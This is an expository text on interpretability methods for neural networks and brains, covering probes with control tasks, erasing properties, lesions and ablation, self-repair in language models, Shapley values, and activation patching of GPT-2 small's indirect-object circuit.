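The probe decodes the tense without error, but tense has no effect on the output. Changing the tense from present to past moves the activation by (1, −1), and the two neurons' effects on the output cancel: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Inspecting the neurons one at a time would wrongly suggest that the network uses tense, because both are tuned to tense and have nonzero output weights.

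In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in research on brains and on networks. But before asking whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to rule out that the probe itself learned the task.

### Control tasks

A probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb by recognising the word, even if the activation contained no information about grammar. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because the same words appear again. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by identifying the word and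 memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo for 45 parts of speech. ELMo is a 2018 language model that gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the word's context.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
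| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes are about equally accurate, but the control shows that the large one can memorise almost anything. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to read there.

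*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor stand-in for a real linguistic task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the label from the language model, without fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, making it the least selective of the methods compared by this measure, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that random labels are unrelated to what the activations encode. An activation that identifies the word contains the information needed to look up its random label.

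Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says more carefully that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has used. Researchers still use the method, for example to check part-of-speech probes in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

Newer work adapts the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run (a technique explained in a later section) will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position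 and trained new probes on them. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 of the real probes reported in the main text beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations therefore carry information about success beyond their position.

### Properties the network doesn't need

A selective probe can still find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks learned only from pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it couldn't help these networks with their task. Others learned from an equally large set of ordinary pairs.

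The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in both tenses, and got nearly the same accuracy for each. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for whether the subject was singular, and for whether the object was, gave similar results.

Much of the information about tense was there before training began, in the word embeddings the networks started with. These are lists of numbers, one for each word, learned earlier from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of the same type with random embeddings and trained it on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That is still above chance, and in artificial tasks networks even encoded properties that were random noise with respect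 to the task. These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced, but the reasoning still applies, because training on a task creates no general pressure to remove information the task doesn't need.

### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should change what the network does. The simplest way is to fit a linear probe with weights **w** and subtract the part of each activation that lies along **w**:

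**h**′ = **h** − (**w**·**h** / **w**·**w**) **w**

In the two-neuron example, **w** points along (1, −1), and the subtraction turns (*s* + *t*, *s* − *t*) into (*s*, *s*). No probe can now read the tense, but the output is still *s*, so the network wasn't using the tense.

Real activations usually carry a property along many directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) therefore fitted a probe, removed its directions, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than guessing the most common label. They did this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, because removing any directions might do damage. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

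| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
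| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and phrase boundaries. A probe reads both well, but erasing the parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, while erasing the boundaries did no damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. The top row is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

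In that experiment BERT could see the word it was predicting, and erasing phrase boundaries from its last layer made no difference. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing them did reduce accuracy slightly. For phrase ends, accuracy fell from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent after random removal. It is therefore too strong to say that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries.

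Erasing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. To check how much this mattered, the experimenters gave BERT the correct label as an extra input and retrained its final step. This restored performance for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed other information too. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a later layer might still recover the property nonlinearly.

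### Relating decoding to what people do

Neuroscientists can't subtract a direction from a person's brain activity, so they look for a relation between decoded information and behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used reaction times. A linear decoder draws a boundary between the activity patterns for, say, animate and inanimate objects. If the brain divides its activity similarly, pictures whose patterns lie far from the boundary should be easy to classify, and people should respond to them quickly. Fifteen people viewed 92 pictures in a scanner while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, 50 other people classified the same pictures online.

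The decoder distinguished animate from inanimate objects at 11,745 locations in the brain. Distance from the boundary predicted reaction times for animate pictures at 6,410 of these locations, but for inanimate pictures at none. The decoder distinguished faces from bodies at 10,661 locations, but distance predicted reaction times for faces at only 226 of them and for bodies at none. It distinguished humans from animals at 4,863 locations, but distance did not predict reaction times for either category at any of them.

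So a map of where a category is decodable can greatly exaggerate how much of the brain is involved in recognising it. The null results are less certain than the positive ones, because a category like bodies contains only some of the 92 pictures and the test could easily miss a weak relation with behaviour. The positive results don't establish causation, as Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge. *Decoding the Brain* treats a link with behaviour as better evidence than decodability alone, but argues that such a link still doesn't show that the brain uses the information.

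### Probes as detectors

Whether a model uses the information a probe reads matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a property is present. A barometer helps forecast storms without causing them. Likewise, a probe could warn an operator that a model is processing a dangerous request even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Sometimes the operator specifically wants information that never reaches the output.

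Probes also require little computation. The model has already computed the activation, so a linear probe on 4,096 numbers adds only 4,096 multiplications. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each piece of text, about two million times as many.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a probe catches 99 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Among a million requests, it flags 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of its alarms are false, so it would be useless for making the final decision, but it is valuable as a first filter because a slower, more accurate check then has to examine only about 1 per cent of the traffic. Training the probe requires labelled examples of the property. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, search for directions without labels, which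 is an advantage mainly when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

A detector can fail when the data change. In the two-neuron example, suppose the probe was built only from sentences that were either plural and past or singular and present. The only activations are then (2, 0) and (0, 0). The second neuron is always zero, so the probe relies on the first and takes half its value as the tense. It makes no errors on held-out sentences of the same kind. But the first neuron is 1 for both singular past and plural present sentences, so the probe returns ½ for either. The activations still contain the tense, and a probe fitted to more varied sentences would read it without error. Testing on a random held-out part of the original data cannot expose this fault, so whoever builds the detector has to test it on data in which the usual correlations are broken.

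## Removing parts: lesions, silencing and ablation

Erasing a property from a layer, as in the BERT experiments, tests whether the network uses that property. An older method is to remove a part and record what the system can no longer do. Neuroscientists call the removal a lesion if it is permanent and silencing or inactivation if it is temporary. Interpretability researchers call it ablation, and do it by overwriting a component's activation while the network runs.

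If removing a part changes a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part, in that system and under those conditions. This doesn't show what the part computes. For example, unplugging a computer's power supply stops every program, even though the power supply computes nothing.

Removal is more informative when it affects some cases and not others. Removing neuron B from either exclusive-or network in the first section causes an error in only one case. Removing neuron A also causes an error in only one case in the difference network, but in the counting network it causes an error whenever any input is on.

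### Dissociations in patients

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have long reasoned from dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. A double dissociation also requires a second patient with the reverse pattern.

The textbook example concerns memory. In 1953 a surgeon treated a patient, H.M., for epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits about as well as other people, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts and events. His case alone doesn't show that short-term and lasting memory use separate mechanisms, because lasting memory might just be more demanding, so that any serious damage would harm it first. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who had injured the left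 side of his brain in a motorcycle accident. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, yet he learned and retained new material normally. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, so neuropsychologists concluded that the two kinds of memory rely on at least partly separate mechanisms.

The conclusion assumes that the brain consists of separable modules and that damage removes one while the others go on working as before. Without this assumption, damage to a single part can produce a double dissociation. Suppose a listener reports a tone whenever the activity of one neuron exceeds a threshold. If damage lowers the threshold, the patient detects every faint tone but also reports tones in silence. If damage raises it, the patient is always right about silence but misses faint tones. The two patients show a double dissociation between "detecting tones" and "recognising silence",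 even though the damage affected the same threshold in both.

### When the damage is sudden

Experimenters can test the other half of the assumption, that the remaining parts carry on as before. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) did so in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by comparing temporary with permanent removal of the same brain areas.

The experimenters trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing motor cortex. But when the experimenters injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed. They then destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed the skill as it had before.

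The songbird experiments show why this can happen. Zebra finches have a small brain area, Nif, that sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif on both sides began singing again after two days, and their songs were close to the originals. Another five birds received the drug muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs now resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

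Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Its activity during song was badly distorted on the first day and had returned to its earlier pattern by the third. They concluded that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after it loses Nif's input. In their computer model, the song recovered when HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability after the loss, though the experimenters couldn't rule out other explanations.

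They propose calling an area permissive for a behaviour if other circuits currently need its activity but get no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation the behaviour requires. By that standard, Nif is permissive for singing a learned song. Someone who had only silenced Nif could easily have concluded that it stores part of the song.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction, because an animal that recovers may be doing the task in a different way. Practice can't explain the finches' recovery, since the birds with damage on both sides didn't sing in the first two days and then produced their individual songs. But recovery can leave the system changed. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted song for 30 to 90 days.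 The birds eventually sang almost as before, but some activity in HVC was still abnormal.

### Silencing one hemisphere, then both

A set of removals can reveal how parts depend on one another even when no single removal does. Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues used this approach in 2016 with mice that had to remember for a few seconds which way to move. During the wait, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. Hu and colleagues considered three possibilities: each hemisphere might maintain the plan by itself, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might need the other.

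The experimenters used a laser to silence one hemisphere briefly during the wait. When they switched the laser off, activity there returned quickly, and the mice moved correctly. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), the activity caught up with where it would have been without the interruption. This was surprising because existing models predicted that it would resume from where it had stopped and so lag behind. The recovery suggested that the missing information had come from somewhere else.

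When the experimenters silenced both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended, and the mice did badly. In the last experiment, they cut the connection between the hemispheres before silencing one. The silenced side no longer recovered, though the other side kept its plan. Either hemisphere can therefore hold the plan alone, and the connection lets an undisturbed hemisphere correct a disturbed one. If the experimenters had only silenced one side, that side would have looked unimportant for the task.

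*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a similar pattern for two areas in the mouse that control the front paws. Silencing either area alone during a delay left the animals' performance intact, and in general silencing both did more harm. Without further experiments like Li's, we can't tell whether the two areas do the same job or other areas compensate.

### What to put in a part's place

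An artificial network does not heal after ablation, and its remaining weights stay fixed. But the next layer still takes the ablated part's output as input, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace it.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for sentences with a singular subject and 11 for sentences with a plural one, and the next layer subtracts 10. The two kinds of sentence are equally common.

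| Ablation | Activation used instead | Result after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 if singular, 11 if plural | −1 if singular, 1 if plural |
| Zero | 0 | −10 for every sentence |
| Mean | 10, the average over many sentences | 0 for every sentence |
| Resampled | The activation from another sentence, 9 or 11 | −1 or 1, regardless of this sentence |

Zero ablation is the crudest method. Its main effect is to send the next layer a "singular" signal for every sentence, ten times as large as any that layer normally receives, rather than to remove the information about number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing about training makes zero a neutral value. Its main experiments used zero ablation, and it repeated them with mean ablation to check that the findings didn't depend on the choice.

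Mean and resampled ablation keep whatever is the same in every sentence, here the constant 10, and remove only what varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because a researcher can study one narrow task without also destroying general grammar. But the effect of the ablation depends on the choice of reference sentences. If they all had plural subjects, the mean would be 11, and mean ablation would leave plural sentences unchanged.

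The mean can also be a value that the part never produces, like the 10 in the table. Resampling avoids this, but the resampled activation may still be combined with other activations in a way that is new to the network. If the neuron's activation comes from a singular sentence while every other part is processing a plural one, no real sentence would produce that state. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that all ablations have this problem to some degree, and that a network's response to these unnatural states can be erratic and easy to misread.

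The differences affect results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components for the reduced model to work, presumably because zeroing irrelevant parts disrupted relevant ones further on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes another option, replacing the part with the constant that harms the model least. Any remaining harm is then harder to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

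### Self-repair in language models

Language models also have something like the mouse's second hemisphere. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with seven billion weights as it completed factual sentences, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another sentence and all later layers are allowed to respond.

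Removing a layer should lower the preferred word's score by at least the layer's direct effect, and by more if later layers relied on it. For most layers the drop was smaller. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. It also made some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower that score, lower it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random parts during training to make a network robust.

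Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it varied greatly from word to word. For some words there was hardly any, and for others the model did better without the head.

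Part of the effect involves no backup. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and everything left comes out larger. Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling increases everything by 2 per cent. The score after ablation is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. For one head they examined closely, on the words where it mattered most, replacing the head's output shrank the stream in about 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and 100 per cent with zero.

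They traced another part to neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind accounts for self-repair generally. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations gradually from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting the neurons. A true backup should respond only once the signal is nearly gone, whereas a part that always opposes the signal should change in proportion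 to it. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion, 52 of them against the signal and 16 with it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two intermediate ones with a median error of 9 per cent of the response's range.

This is good evidence against sudden switching in those components. It is weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two figures come from different components and tasks.

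Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) still describe some heads as dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In a small model that chooses which of two names completes a sentence, removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Their method measures the effect of removing each component both with the main heads present and with them gone, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Because the method compares only two states, the result fits either a part that switches on when the main heads are removed or one that was counteracting them all along.

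They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. Researchers can't distinguish the two by improving single ablations, so they have to remove parts in combination.

### Averaging over every combination

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. In 2004 Alon Keinan and colleagues applied his solution to lesions. If every part is removed and the parts are then put back one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the improvement in performance when it returns, averaged over all possible orders.

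Write *v*(*S*) for performance when only the parts in the set *S* are working, and |*S*| for the number of parts in *S*. With *n* parts in total,

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come back before *i*. The values of all the parts add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and one with nothing working.

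The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus are a natural example of redundant parts, since each can trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* describes how animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only passing difficulties, while animals that lose both have lasting ones. In an idealised version with two parts, A and B, performance is 1 if either part works and 0 if neither does, so removing either one alone changes nothing. If both are removed and A is restored first, A raises performance from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing. If B is restored first, the roles are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each part's value is (1 + 0) / 2 = ½.

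| | Neither works | Only A | Only B | Both | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In the bottom row, two parts that are useless without each other also get ½ each, so the Shapley value doesn't reveal how the parts are organised. The interaction between them, *v*(both) − *v*(only A) − *v*(only B) + *v*(neither), does distinguish the two cases, because it is −1 when either part is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

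An exact calculation requires measuring performance with every combination of parts, and *n* parts have 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 parts. The small model that Gong and colleagues studied has 144 attention heads, and so about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Researchers therefore sample random orders. A thousand orders for 144 heads would take about 144,000 evaluations, each over a whole set of test sentences, and a value near ½ like those above would have a standard error of about 0.016. Removing every pair of heads takes 10,296 evaluations but doesn't reveal backups that matter only when three or more heads are gone.

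An exact analysis of just ten brain areas using permanent lesions would need 1,024 groups of animals, because the lesions can't be undone. Ablations in artificial networks can be undone, but on average half of the other parts are missing when a given part is restored, so most of the score comes from networks far more damaged than any that a single ablation produces. The choice between zero, mean and resampled ablation matters even more here because the researcher replaces dozens of parts at once.

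## Replacing internal states: activation patching

Resampled ablation replaces a part's activation with one from another sentence. Activation patching uses the same operation, but the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in a known way and lead to different answers. The researcher then copies the part's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. This can show that the part carries the difference between the inputs, not just that the network depends on it.

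Suppose the clean input to a language model is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted input replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John".

1. Run the model on both inputs and store every activation.
2. Run it again on one of the inputs. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored one from the other input.
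3. Let all later components compute their activations as usual from the altered state.
4. Compare the output with that of the unaltered run.

A common output measure for this task is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If that difference is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to 0 in the corrupted run has closed half of the gap between the two runs. The difference is more informative than one name's score because a part that only makes names in general more likely raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

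Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether this makes the right answer less likely. Denoising does the reverse, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether this restores the right answer. The two tests can give opposite results, even though they look similar.

### Two gates

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the difference with two logic gates. Suppose component C receives the outputs of A and B, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

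If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, so noising A changes C from 1 to 0. Denoising A does nothing, because B is still 0. If C is an OR gate, it outputs 1 when either input is 1, so noising A does nothing, because B is still 1. Denoising A changes C from 0 to 1. A researcher who tests one part at a time will therefore find the inputs of an AND gate only by noising and those of an OR gate only by denoising.

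*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Y*(*r*, *m*) is the output when the network runs on input *r* but the component's activation comes from input *m*, where each input is either clean (1) or corrupted (0).

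- Noising measures the natural indirect effect: NIE = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0).
- Denoising measures the pure indirect effect: PIE = *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0).
- The interaction is the first minus the second: INT = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0).

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. (Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what denoising measures, so the names differ between papers.)

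| Gate | *Y*(1, 1) | *Y*(1, 0) | *Y*(0, 1) | *Y*(0, 0) | Noising, NIE | Denoising, PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The OR row shows why redundant parts look unimportant. A has an effect of 1 by itself, but an interaction of −1 cancels it. Partial overlap produces a milder version of this. Suppose two heads would each raise the right answer's score by 3, but later layers cap the total at 4. Noising either head lowers the score from 4 to 3, so each seems to contribute only 1, yet noising both lowers the score by 4. Denoising either one raises it from 0 to 3, so the interaction is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. Most researchers measure importance in transformers by noising, so they are most likely to miss redundant parts.

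### Following one path

Patching a component also changes everything that depends on it, so the effect may pass through many later parts. Path patching isolates the effect along one route. Suppose head H adds twice its activation directly to the output, and a later head, G, copies H's activation and adds three times that value. H's activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so noising H lowers the output by 5, of which 2 comes from the direct route and 3 from the route through G.

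To measure the direct route, the researcher corrupts H but holds G at its clean activation, and the output falls by 2. To measure the route through G, the researcher computes G's activation with H corrupted, then puts only that activation into an otherwise clean run, and the output falls by 3.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model dates from 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To make the corrupted inputs,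 the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

They worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the output identified five heads with a strong direct effect, three that raised the right name's score and two that lowered it. They then looked for heads that influenced the three that raised it. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each position up to that one, and takes a value from the positions that match. Patching the paths into the three heads' queries revealed another group of heads, and repeating the step revealed the heads that fed into that group. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

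| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect the repeat by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
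| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The paths alone don't establish these roles, so Wang and colleagues tested them separately. To check that name movers copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

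The researchers also used activation patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. These heads might mark the repeated name, "John", or the place where it first occurred. The researchers made sentences in which the two clues conflicted and patched in the heads' activations from those sentences. The score difference was then roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. The heads therefore pass on both clues, but position affects the score more. With both reversed, the difference was −3.16, so "John" outscored "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" had outscored "John" before patching.

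Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the score difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads now writing the right name. They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because its training included dropout. Dropout can't fully explain such effects, since McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without it.

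### Scoring a circuit

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over the three-name sentences. The score difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it.

Closely matching the full model doesn't show that a circuit includes every part the model uses. A smaller circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads that the model uses, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. If a model has two redundant circuits, either one alone can be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and checking that the two still agreed. They agreed when heads were removed at random or one type at a time, but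 a search for the most damaging combinations found disagreements of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original score difference. The circuit also includes only attention heads. It doesn't explain what the layers of ordinary neurons do, although removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

The explanation did make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues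 acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Noising and denoising the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts generated in the same way. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Type | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
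|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that head 9.6, one of the three name movers, harms the task. If they used only denoising instead, they would discard head 8.6, which ranks first under noising.

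The corrupted prompts explain the denoising results. A name mover's clean activation contains "Mary", so it raises that name's score even in a run about other people. An S-inhibition head's clean activation only steers the name movers away from a position. In the corrupted run, the name movers have other names to copy, so steering them doesn't raise the score of "Mary". S-inhibition heads matter only in combination with the rest of the circuit, like the inputs of an AND gate.

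The reanalysis also suggests that "backup" is too simple a label. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, so they would be the obvious candidates to take over. But noising the name movers changed the effects of three of these four by no more than 0.02 each, and those three seem to have been contributing all along. Head 10.2, which attends equally to both names, fits the label better because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These results don't directly contradict the 2022 experiment, which averaged activations over many sentences and counted only direct effects on the output.

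The effect of noising a group of heads is even harder to predict from the effects of noising single heads. Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised.

### When the two directions agree

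If the output depends on the component through one number *m*, and on everything that bypasses the component through another number *b*, the interaction is

INT = (change in *m*) × (average of ∂²*Y*/∂*m*∂*b*) × (change in *b*).

For the AND gate, *Y* = *mb*, so the second derivative is 1. Both changes are also 1, so the interaction is 1. If *Y* = *m* + *b*, the second derivative is 0, so the interaction is 0 however large the changes are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for activations with many dimensions. Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the two inputs barely differ, or when the later layers only add up what they receive.

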